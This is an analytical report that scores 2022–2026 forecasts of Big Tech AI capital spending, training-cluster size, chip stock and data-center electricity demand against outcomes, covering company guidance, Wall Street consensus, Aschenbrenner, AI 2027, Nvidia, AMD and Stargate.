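| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | 0.91 |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | 0.90 |
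| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | 0.89 |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | 0.82 |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | 0.88 |

The companies made all their large increases by July. After that, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its figure by the same amount because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October figures. Microsoft's low ratio is weak evidence about the company's own forecasting, because the January number was Fitzgerald's guess. The other three companies' January figures were about 10% below their October ones.

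If October's guidance proves right, 2026 will be the third year in a row in which the companies' first figures were too low, though by less than before. But the year isn't over, and meeting the guidance would require an unusually large increase in spending in the fourth quarter. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September and would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion, compared with $51 billion in the third quarter. Meta had spent $86 billion and would need to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion, compared with $35 billion in the third quarter.

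Meta's spending has jumped that much before. It rose 61% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, but only 14% between the same quarters of 2025. Another 14% rise would bring its 2026 total to about $126 billion, almost exactly the middle of the range it forecast in January, so it would not have needed to raise that forecast.

By contrast, the guidance from Amazon and Microsoft looks too low. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, including about $297 billion by these two. To stay within their combined guidance of $390 billion, they could spend only another $93 billion in the fourth quarter, about 25% less than in the third. Inconsistent accounting is a more likely explanation than a sudden drop, since Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Amazon's $220 billion guidance is for "cash CapEx", while Fitzgerald includes finance leases in Amazon's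 actual spending, so the guidance would look too low even if Amazon hit it exactly.

### Forecast, decision or signal

A company's spending guidance is partly a forecast of its own decisions. Meta gave its first range for 2022 before it had set a budget, and in October 2025 it was still working through its capacity plans for 2026. Its 2023 guidance was wrong because it later changed its plans. If it had built the data centers it had planned, it would presumably have spent close to the $36.5 billion midpoint.

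Meta changed its plans in 2024 and 2025 because it had underestimated how much computing it would need. In October 2025, it wrote that its needs had grown beyond what it had expected just a quarter earlier. A company sets its own spending, but it has to predict demand. An outside forecaster would have had to predict the same demand without seeing the company's orders or usage.

Investors also react to guidance, which gives companies a reason to choose their numbers carefully. When Meta cut its spending plans in February 2023, Reuters ran the headline *Meta stuns Street with lower costs, big buyback, upbeat sales*. In October 2025, Meta's shares plunged after it warned of higher spending in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the plan, saying Meta wanted to be sure it wasn't "underinvesting".

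A company that expects investors to punish high spending guidance might start with a low figure and raise it gradually. The low first figures since 2024 fit that explanation, but Meta's earlier record doesn't. Its first figure for 2022 was almost exact, and its first for 2023 was far too high, at a time when investors were eager for cuts. Investors also don't always punish high guidance. Meta's first range for 2025 was well above what analysts expected, yet the company's shares had risen 9% about two weeks later, according to S&P Global. Fast-growing demand explains the low figures at least as well as deliberate caution does.

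The final guidance was accurate mostly because of revisions during the year. Across the four years, Meta's first figure missed by an average of 16% and its last by only 1%. But by the time Meta gave its last figure, it had spent 62% to 72% of the year's total. Only the fourth quarter was left to forecast, and nearly a month of it had passed. The next table compares the fourth-quarter spending implied by the October guidance with the actual figure and with third-quarter spending, in billions of dollars.

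| Year | Spent by end of September | Fourth quarter implied by guidance | Actual fourth quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71% | 9.7 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 2023 | 72% | 7.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 2024 | 62% | 14.6 | 14.8 | 9.2 |
| 2025 | 69% | 20.9 | 22.1 | 19.4 |

On this stricter test, Meta's errors were still 1% to 6%. Assuming that the fourth quarter would match the third would have been slightly more accurate in 2022, but 13% to 38% too low in the other three years. In 2024, Meta's forecast was within 2% even though spending jumped by 61% in one quarter. Extrapolating a trend would have missed that jump, but Meta presumably knew what it had ordered and when the equipment would arrive.

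The companies don't have that kind of knowledge about longer periods, and their control over spending is limited even within a year. Microsoft made its October 2026 cut because other companies delivered late. A shortage of cash may also come to limit spending. In the 12 months to September 2026, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capex) fell 70% from a year earlier to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

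The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, only descriptions. Alphabet, for example, says its capex will "increase significantly". Meta's past descriptions of this kind were right about the direction of its spending. In October 2024 it expected "significant" growth in 2025, and its spending rose by 84% that year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total in 2027, which would require growth of about 37% from the middle of the October range.

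Alphabet has less freedom to cut capex than Meta had in 2022. At the end of September 2026, it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for the year. These commitments run for several years and include energy and inventory, so they aren't a direct measure of future capex. But they make a sudden cut harder, so Alphabet's guidance should be less likely to turn out far too high.

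## What financial analysts expected the companies to spend

Financial analysts can see the companies' guidance and correct it, but lately their forecasts have been even lower than the guidance. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, they expected the largest technology companies to raise capex by about 20% that year. It rose 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. Their forecasts for 2023, when spending fell slightly, had been too high.

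### How a consensus estimate is made

Analysts at banks and brokerages each follow a group of companies and keep a spreadsheet model for each one, projecting its revenue, costs, profit and capex several years ahead. Data services such as Bloomberg, FactSet and S&P Global's Visible Alpha collect these forecasts and average them to get the consensus estimate. The individual forecasts can differ a good deal. In April 2024, Visible Alpha reported a consensus profit margin of 45% for Microsoft's main cloud division, from 14 analysts whose figures ranged from 41% to 50%.

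Analysts have good reasons to stay close to a company's guidance. The company knows what it has ordered, and an analyst who departs from its figure and is wrong will look worse than one who is wrong along with everyone else. Even the bolder forecasts tend not to differ much from the rest. In January 2024, Dan Salmon of New Street Research expected Alphabet to spend $40.2 billion that year, compared with a consensus of about $36.5 billion, according to MediaPost's *How Much Do Amazon, Google, Microsoft Spend And Earn From AI?* Alphabet spent $52.5 billion.

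There is no single consensus for the whole group, because sources count different things. In July 2026, FactSet (2026) put the five largest hyperscalers' capex at over $690 billion for fiscal 2026, while Bloomberg's figure for the year was $777 billion. Epoch AI's series includes new finance leases as well as cash purchases, which raises the total. A 10% difference between two sources may therefore come entirely from what they count.

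### The record from 2023 to 2026

Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the combined spending of five companies at $97 billion in 2020. Spending rose to $131 billion the next year and $159 billion in 2022, slipped to $154 billion in 2023, then jumped to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion a year later. The companies are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (Baynes, 2026).

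The often-repeated claim that analysts keep underestimating this spending goes back to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Goldman gave only growth rates. Analysts expected roughly 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, but actual growth was over 50% in both years. Applying 20% growth to Vanguard's series gives $185 billion for 2024 and $289 billion for 2025. In August 2025 the investment bank Jefferies expected the same five companies to spend $417 billion that year, $126 billion more than it had forecast a year earlier, according to Investing.com's *Big 3 + Meta and Oracle now expected to spend $417B* (2025). Its earlier forecast was therefore $291 billion, close to the $289 billion calculated from Vanguard's series.

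In late February 2026, analysts expected the companies to spend $667 billion that year, according to a Goldman count cited in Finviz's *AI Overdrive*. That was $127 billion more than when companies began reporting their fourth-quarter results, which puts the consensus at the start of the year at $540 billion.

The nearest equivalent for 2023 is a single bank's forecast. In July 2022, Bank of America expected eight cloud companies (Vanguard's five and three Chinese ones) to raise capex by 10.5% in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *With Cloud Capex Correction Due, BofA Resets Chipmaker Expectations* (2022). At that growth rate, Vanguard's five would have spent $176 billion in 2023.

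The table compares these forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that repeats the previous year's growth and one that assumes no change. Error factors are in brackets.

| Year | Outcome | Analysts | Previous year's growth repeated | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $154 billion | $176 billion (1.14) | $193 billion (1.25) | $159 billion (1.03) |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $185 billion (0.77) | $149 billion (0.62) | $154 billion (0.64) |
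| 2025 | $416 billion | $289 billion (0.70) | $377 billion (0.91) | $241 billion (0.58) |
| 2026 | $777 billion (consensus in July) | $540 billion (0.69) | $718 billion (0.92) | $416 billion (0.54) |

Analysts missed 59% of the growth in spending in 2024 and 67% in 2025, and they are on course to miss about 58% in 2026. Repeating the previous year's growth rate would have missed only 18% in 2025, when the boom continued. But this method did much worse than the analysts in 2024, because it projected the small decline of 2023 into a boom, and it also did worse in 2023. From 2023 to 2025, the two methods were about equally accurate, each wrong by a factor of about 1.3 on average.

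A better trend line is easy to find in hindsight. Epoch fits an exponential curve to the companies' spending since mid-2023, but a forecaster in January 2024 would have had only about two quarters of that data and no particular reason to start the curve in mid-2023.

### The year analysts were too high

The 2023 error is smaller than the later ones, and it may overstate how wrong analysts were in January of that year. Bank of America made its forecast six months earlier and warned that it might have to lower the forecast, because many cloud companies depended on advertising and online shopping. By December 2022 the market-research firm Dell'Oro Group expected cloud companies to enter a "digestion cycle", in which they use what they have already bought (*Cloud Deceleration Expected in 2023*, 2022). But an analyst at Synergy, another research firm, still expected 2023 to be "another banner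 year" for capex, according to Fierce Network's *AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft continue their capex climb*.

The fall in capex in 2023 also had little to do with AI. Amazon's finance chief, quoted in S&P Global (2023), told investors that the company's capex would drop from $59 billion to slightly more than $50 billion because it was spending less on warehouses and transport. Its spending on cloud infrastructure, including for generative AI, would rise. Amazon's expected cut was larger than the five companies' combined fall of $5 billion. An analyst could therefore have correctly predicted that AI investment would rise in 2023 and still have overestimated total capex.

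### An example from August 2025

In late August 2025, analysts at the brokerage Roth Capital Partners called Wall Street's capex forecasts for 2026 "conservative". Nguyen and Bary, in *A $400 billion bonanza*, report the forecasts for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which can be scored as follows:

1. Analysts expected the four to spend $350 billion in 2025 and $402 billion in 2026, an increase of 15%.
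2. The 2025 figure was $115 billion above the previous year's, so the four had spent $235 billion in 2024.
3. The midpoint of the companies' October 2026 guidance was $730 billion.
4. The error factor is 402 ÷ 730, or 0.55.
5. The share of growth missed since 2024 is log(730 ÷ 402) ÷ log(730 ÷ 235), or 53%.

The choice of starting year makes the analysts look more accurate than they were. By August they already knew most of what the companies would spend in 2025. If growth is measured from their $350 billion estimate for that year, they missed 81% of it.

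Microsoft's leases could explain part of the gap, but leaving Microsoft out hardly changes the result. Subtracting the other three companies' 2025 guidance or current spending rate from $350 billion leaves only about $78 billion for Microsoft, so the forecast probably excluded finance leases, while Microsoft's $170 billion for 2026 may include them. On the same arithmetic, analysts expected the other three to spend about $315 billion in 2026, and October's guidance was $560 billion, for an error factor of 0.56. Analysts were furthest off on Alphabet, whose spending they expected to rise by $9 billion in 2026, to about $94 billion. It now plans to spend around $200 billion.

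Roth was right that the forecasts were low, though "conservative" turned out to be a mild word for them.

### Consensus and guidance at the same date

The analysts' figures were well below the companies' own even just before the companies announced them. In early 2025, Alphabet said it would spend $75 billion that year, when the consensus was $58.7 billion, and Meta announced $60–65 billion against a consensus of $50.7 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). (These consensus figures may have been stale. The same two numbers appear in S&P Global's *Big Tech Earnings Reviews* (2025) with a date of early November 2024.)

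Meta spent $72.2 billion, so the consensus had an error factor of 0.70 and missed 58% of the year's growth, while the guidance had an error factor of 0.87 and missed 24%. Analysts raised their forecast for Amazon from $85 billion in November to $106 billion in February. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts Amazon's spending at $134.7 billion, so the increase removed about half of the analysts' error, measured in logarithms.

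The gap was larger a year later. On January 26, 2026, Otto (2026), in *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview*, reported a consensus of almost $500 billion for the year for five companies, including Apple. Within about two weeks, three of the five, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, had announced plans that totaled $505 billion. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Tech*, a report from the credit-research firm CreditSights, wrote that the new guidance exceeded their own estimates for all three companies, which were already substantially above consensus. They raised their forecast for the five hyperscalers from about $620 billion to about $750 billion.

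The companies issue guidance a few weeks after the start-of-year consensus, and the delay matters only because of what they disclose in that time. The next table shows the consensus for 2026 capex over 20 months.

| Date | Consensus for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $314 billion |
| Before third-quarter results, autumn 2025 | $465 billion |
| December 2025 | $527 billion |
| Before fourth-quarter results, January 2026 | $540 billion |
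| Late February 2026 | $667 billion |
| August 2026 | $794 billion |

The first figure comes from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an investment firm's note from late 2025. Barton gives a consensus of about $518 billion for 2026, 65% higher than at the start of 2025. The earlier consensus was therefore about $314 billion, less than the companies went on to spend in 2025. The other figures are Goldman Sachs counts, the last of them from *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026).

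### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Longer-range estimates have risen even more. Alphabet's estimated capex for fiscal 2027 rose from an initial $82 billion to $301 billion by August 2026, according to an analysis by the financial weekly Barron's in Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*. The estimates for 2027 had risen by 262% at Oracle, 162% at Meta, 147% at Amazon and 78% at Microsoft. The average increase for the five companies was 183%, compared with 33% over the past decade.

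These figures are revisions, and the forecast errors can't be measured until 2027 is over. The 33% suggests that early capex estimates for these companies usually rose even before the boom.

Goldman's strategists said in August 2026 that the consensus for 2027 was "likely too conservative". They had allowed for this bias fairly well in December 2025, when they thought that 2026 spending could exceed the $527 billion consensus by as much as $200 billion, based on the size of past technology booms. Their upper figure of $727 billion was about 6% below the consensus in July 2026.

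### Why the forecasts were low

Analysts wait for companies to report before they revise their forecasts. Between autumn 2025 and late February 2026, the consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose by $202 billion, and about $189 billion of that came during two rounds of quarterly results. This explains the timing of the revisions, but not why the earlier forecasts were so far below the guidance the companies were about to give.

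The forecasts were probably too low because analysts expected growth to return to normal. The five companies' capex had grown an average of 17% a year from 2020 to 2023, so a forecast of 20% for 2024 was close to the recent average. A year later, after growth of 56%, analysts again expected about 20%. In late 2025, according to Goldman, they expected growth to fall from 75% in the third quarter to 49% in the fourth and 25% by the end of 2026. Instead, spending at the four largest companies was 84% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, by Fitzgerald's count.

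Forecasters outside the stock market also underestimated spending. In January 2024, Dell'Oro predicted that worldwide data-center capex would grow 11% that year (Alsop, 2024, *Amazon, Meta, and enterprise spend to drive data centre growth*). It grew 51%, to $455 billion, according to CIO Dive. Dell'Oro missed more than three-quarters of the growth, a larger share than the stock analysts missed, so Wall Street's habits can't fully explain the underestimates.

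Some analysts may have expected companies to cut back partly because they doubted that the spending would pay off. Capex was growing faster than revenue, and Roth's analysts noted that its share of revenue could peak in 2026. Citi estimated that AI would bring in only $43 billion of revenue in 2025. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and whether the spending would pay off is a separate question from how much companies would spend. Roth thought the forecasts were too low regardless of when the returns arrived. The doubts are clearer in share prices. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its 2026 plan in July. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value on October 30, partly because of AI spending, although a poor forecast from Intel contributed.

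Supply limits are the weakest explanation for the low forecasts. A shortage of power or chips holds down actual spending, which should make forecasts too high. It could make them too low only if analysts overestimated the shortage. Amazon's management did call power "the single biggest constraint" in 2025, and Goldman expected bottlenecks or investors to limit capex before a lack of cash did. Scarcity may even have pushed spending up. *Mag 7 earnings* (Porter, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the companies were saying that a lack of computing capacity was limiting their growth more than a lack of customers, and capex pays for new capacity.

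### Whether current forecasts are too low

The consensus forecast for 2027 is about $1.1 trillion in Vanguard's chart. The three years in which the forecasts were too low all belong to one boom, so they are much weaker evidence that the 2027 forecast is also too low than three independent tests would be. The last time spending turned down, analysts' forecasts were too high. The companies will spend about $1.6 trillion in 2027 if the forecast proves as wrong as the one for 2025, and about $965 billion if it proves as wrong as the one for 2023.

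In August 2026, Goldman's leading indicators, which include chip rental prices and Asian imports of chipmaking equipment, were near the top of their range since 2022, so a sudden drop in spending didn't look imminent. But the companies now fund more of the spending with debt. According to Baynes, the five issued about $35 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) says that past investment booms ended when new projects no longer earned more than their financing costs, after which companies cut back. It describes the move from cash to debt as the main risk this time.

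Analysts have also raised their growth forecasts. In August 2025 they expected spending to grow 15% in the following year, and in July 2026 they expected about 42%. Correcting the newer forecast by the size of the earlier error would count part of that increase twice.

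## What scenario writers and chip executives projected for the build-out

While stock analysts kept expecting growth to return to normal, a few scenario writers and chip executives expected the boom to last for years. Their projections looked extreme at the time. Among those whose dates have passed, most projections of spending and hardware were about right or too low, but most projections of the largest training run were too high.

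### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. One chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, projects the largest training cluster up to 2030.

Aschenbrenner started from GPT-4's cluster of about 25,000 A100s, which he counted as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Renting it for two to three years at $1 per chip-hour would cost about $500 million. He thought the often-quoted cost of $100 million for GPT-4 was a mistake, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months. He assumed that clusters would grow 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year, in line with training compute, and use one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

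| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Largest known data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | (starting point) |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000 in September 2024 |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.475 million, 1.25 GW, about $47 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | Not yet due |
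| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar figure for the 2030 cluster is less well supported than his other projections. He assumed that each dollar would buy 35% more computation every year. Combined with his other numbers, that implies a cost of about $450 billion. A trillion would have to include other costs, such as the new power plants he expected developers to build.

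The outcomes for size and power come from Epoch AI, whose estimates for Colossus 2 are from late November 2026. The cost outcome is based on the price per H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which in August put the site at $35.8 billion for 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The 2024 row was hardly a forecast, since companies had already ordered the chips. Aschenbrenner did very well on the 2026 row, which is a real test. He counted from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, so his trend reaches one million H100-equivalents in August 2026 and about 1.4 million by the end of November. The error factor is 0.95 using the November figure and 0.68 using one million. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI (2026). That is 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 3.2-fold in his trend.

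His power forecast was slightly low. Colossus 2's 1.25 gigawatts covers only its computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20–50%. The difference is no larger than the uncertainty in the data, because Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

However, Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters, and three companies share Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI (formed when SpaceX absorbed xAI), Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. GPT-6 Astra was trained on about 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. His projection was two to four times as large, depending on when in 2026 the run took place. He was right about how large a site companies would build, but he overestimated how much of it they would devote to a single model.

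The 10 gigawatts in the 2028 row already looks too high for any single site. The largest planned data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.3 gigawatts. Even gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so developers would need to have started on a site that large by now. They could still reach 10 gigawatts by linking several sites, a possibility Aschenbrenner mentioned.

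### His path for total investment

Aschenbrenner also projected the world's total AI investment, which he expected to double every year:

| Year | Annual AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | About 100 million |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions |

No company reports AI investment separately, so the outcomes are also estimates from models. Goldman Sachs starts from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales, adds the cost of the buildings and power those chips need, and gets $765 billion of AI capex in 2026. Aschenbrenner's projection of $500 billion is about two-thirds of that and about half of Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $1 trillion a year for AI hardware.

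Most of the error came from his starting figure for 2024, which was too low. The AI 2027 forecast, described below, later put AI data-center spending that year at $270 billion, nearly twice his figure. Growth from $270 billion to $765 billion works out to 1.7-fold a year, slightly less than the 1.8-fold growth in his table.

Investment grew this fast even though revenue fell short of Aschenbrenner's expectations. He thought one company might be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites about $60 billion as the most generous estimate in March 2026. It rates his prediction of a surge in investment as his most clearly vindicated claim.

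He was also much closer than Wall Street on Nvidia's revenue. By his account, analysts expected $120 billion to $130 billion in 2025, while he thought it would obviously exceed $200 billion. Nvidia's data-center sales alone came to $131 billion between February and October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rate of $175 billion a year.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its hardware figures came from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which worked through the supply chain rather than extending a spending trend. Dean projected that chip efficiency would grow 1.35-fold a year and that chip production, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, would grow 1.65-fold a year. Together, these rates would increase the world's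 stock of AI computing power about 2.25-fold a year.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20.2 million sold | 0.89 |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 49 million at current growth | 0.8 |
| AI data-center spending, 2026 | $600 billion | $765 billion (Goldman's model) | 0.78 |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) | 1.0 |
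| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| Largest run finished by May 2025 (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 |
| Largest run finished by February 2026 (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 |

The 20.2 million comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026). It includes chips that had been sold but weren't yet running at the end of the year, so Dean's 18 million may have been closer than it looks. The 2026 estimate is rough. It uses Dean's own figure for the stock at the end of 2024 (8.5 million) to work out 2025 sales, then multiplies those by the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports. Dean also forecast $400 billion of AI data-center spending for 2025, which is close to the five largest hyperscalers' $416 billion of capex, but the two totals don't cover the same things.

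The exact match on OpenAI's 2025 costs is partly luck, because another of Dean's tables has the leading company spending only $12.5 billion that year and $30 billion in 2026.

Dean probably underestimated power use in 2026, assuming 700 watts per H100-equivalent, including cooling, for a world total of 29 gigawatts. Colossus 2 needs about 845 watts per H100-equivalent for its computing hardware alone. The 99 data centers that Epoch tracks already have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. In September, when Epoch tracked 86 sites, those held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Even if the 99 hold 60%, the world total would be 34 gigawatts, assuming other sites use as much power per unit of compute.

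The forecast of the world's chips was accurate, but the forecasts for training runs were far less so. Dean had the leading company's budget about right but expected 40% of its compute to go to training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took less than 10% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. The forecast for the largest run was therefore eight times too high.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) similarly judged compute growth mostly on pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. The project was grading its own scenario and had an interest in a good grade, but outside estimates support both judgments.

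### Forecasts from companies that sell the chips

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that the four largest hyperscalers were spending about $600 billion a year, twice as much as two years earlier. The four spent about $380 billion in 2025, so his figure was about 1.6 times the actual amount. When SiliconANGLE asked about the discrepancy, Nvidia replied that the number covered data-center infrastructure spending across the whole industry.

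That version holds up much better. Dell'Oro's figures imply that worldwide data-center capex was about $300 billion in 2023. Doubling that gives Huang's $600 billion, and reaching it in 2025 would have required only 32% growth from 2024. The four companies alone plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026, so even the mistaken version was only about a year early.

Huang has also forecast Nvidia's own sales, first at $500 billion from its Blackwell and Rubin chips, then at more than $1 trillion between 2025 and 2027, according to Zuhair in *NVIDIA Sees Compute Revenue Exploding to $1 Trillion in Just Two Years*. With 2025 sales at a rate of $175 billion a year, Nvidia would need about $825 billion more over the following two years to reach $1 trillion.

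Lisa Su, chief executive of Nvidia's rival AMD, has repeatedly raised her estimate of the market for AI accelerators (chips specialized for AI):

| Date | Su's estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Over $150 billion in 2027 | Far too low |
| December 2023 | $400 billion in 2027 | Probably reached in 2026 |
| October 2024 | $500 billion in 2028 | Not yet due |
| November 2025 | $1 trillion in 2030, now including other data-center processors and networking | Not yet due |

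Nvidia's sales of computing hardware, excluding networking, were already running at $148 billion a year in 2025. Situational Awareness treats Su's $400 billion estimate as equivalent to at least $700 billion of total AI spending. By the same ratio, Goldman's $765 billion for 2026 implies about $440 billion of accelerators, a year ahead of Su's date. Goldman's figure isn't an independent check, though, because it is based on forecasts for Nvidia by analysts who listen to Huang.

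Chip sellers benefit from high forecasts, which support their share prices, encourage suppliers to expand and make customers worry about missing out. But sellers also see orders that outsiders don't, and so far their forecasts of market size have mostly been too low.

Companies further up the supply chain have a different incentive, because they pay for the factories if demand falls short. TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, expected AI demand to grow 50% a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix planned for 60%. Sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year. With Dean's 1.35-fold gain in efficiency, that implies the amount of silicon grew about 85% a year. The comparison is rough, but both manufacturers seem to have been too cautious.

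Self-interest is easier to see in claims about what a company has already built. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI puts the site at 239 megawatts in January and 490 in April, and expects it to reach 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027, ten months later than Musk said.

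### Stargate and OpenAI's commitments

Stargate is harder to score because it began as a pledge. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced plans at the White House for the new venture to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, including $100 billion immediately.

The main result so far is a Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts it at 1.02 million H100-equivalents, 824 megawatts and $31.2 billion on November 1, 2026. Its construction was slower than Epoch had expected. According to Epoch's *Changelog*, a post by Oracle implied that only about 200 megawatts were running in late April, and Epoch moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. None of the six other US Stargate sites on Epoch's list had any computing capacity when Epoch last checked them, between February and April 2026.

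Abilene's cost is about 6% of the $500 billion pledged, and 44% of the four years had passed. This doesn't make the pledge false, because data centers take about two years to build and Epoch's figure leaves out money already spent on unfinished sites. One of these, in New Mexico, is due to reach 1.75 gigawatts in 2028. Until the deadline in January 2029, supporters can cite the construction and critics can cite the shortfall. The announcement described an intention and didn't specify which sites or whose money would count.

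OpenAI has also changed what it counts. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years, covering contracts with many suppliers. By February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and a contract to buy capacity isn't the same as money spent. If the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and starts from the $50 billion planned for 2026, spending needs to grow about 45% a year, much more slowly than in 2026, when it roughly tripled.

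OpenAI internally expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of capacity in 2027, Epoch AI reports. The company used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. To reach 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025.

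## Forecasts of data-center electricity demand against observed growth

Most of the checkable forecasts of data-center electricity use by utilities and energy agencies were within about 20% of the outcome. Forecasts based on how much power developers have requested from utilities are much higher, and the evidence so far suggests that they are too high.

### Four quantities called "demand"

People use "data-center demand" for at least four different things:

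- The energy that data centers use in a year, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). The world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary from the International Energy Agency.
- Installed capacity, in gigawatts (GW), which is the most power that finished sites can draw.
- Peak load, also in gigawatts, which is the most power they actually draw at any one moment.
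- Connection requests, which are the gigawatts developers have asked utilities for, whether or not they end up building anything.

Energy and peak load are linked by the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load:

energy in a year (TWh) = peak load (GW) × load factor × 8.76

The Virginia utility Dominion reported a load factor of 82% for its large data centers in 2024.

US figures for 2025 differ widely depending on whether they measure installed capacity, peak load or average load. Installed capacity was over 47 GW at the end of the year, according to figures from the research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) reported by Utility Dive. The IEA puts the US share of the world's data-center market at 43–44%, which implies about 210 TWh of electricity use, or an average load of 24 GW. At Dominion's load factor, the peak would be about 29 GW, roughly 60% of installed capacity. This calculation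 is rough because the two organizations may count different sites and some of the 47 GW opened late in the year. Still, a gap is expected, because operators fill data centers with servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first.

Even specialists confuse these quantities. The BNEF analyst quoted by Utility Dive put US data-center "demand" in 2025 at almost 50 GW, which is the figure for capacity. In *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, the clean-energy nonprofit RMI says that national peak load could grow sixfold to 166 GW by 2030. The US peak is already above 800 GW. Planners expect it to grow by 166 GW, and that growth forecast rose sixfold.

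### Counting chips and counting customers

A bottom-up model starts with the equipment:

load = chips in service × power per chip × overhead × utilization

Overhead, which covers cooling and power losses, is 1.1 to 1.2 at the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 at older ones, according to IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The computing hardware at Colossus 2 draws up to 1.25 GW. With overhead of 1.2 to 1.5, the site would draw 1.5 to 1.9 GW, and at an 82% load factor it would use 11 to 13 TWh a year. The IEA's global model makes a similar calculation from the chip industry's projections of server shipments for the next five years.

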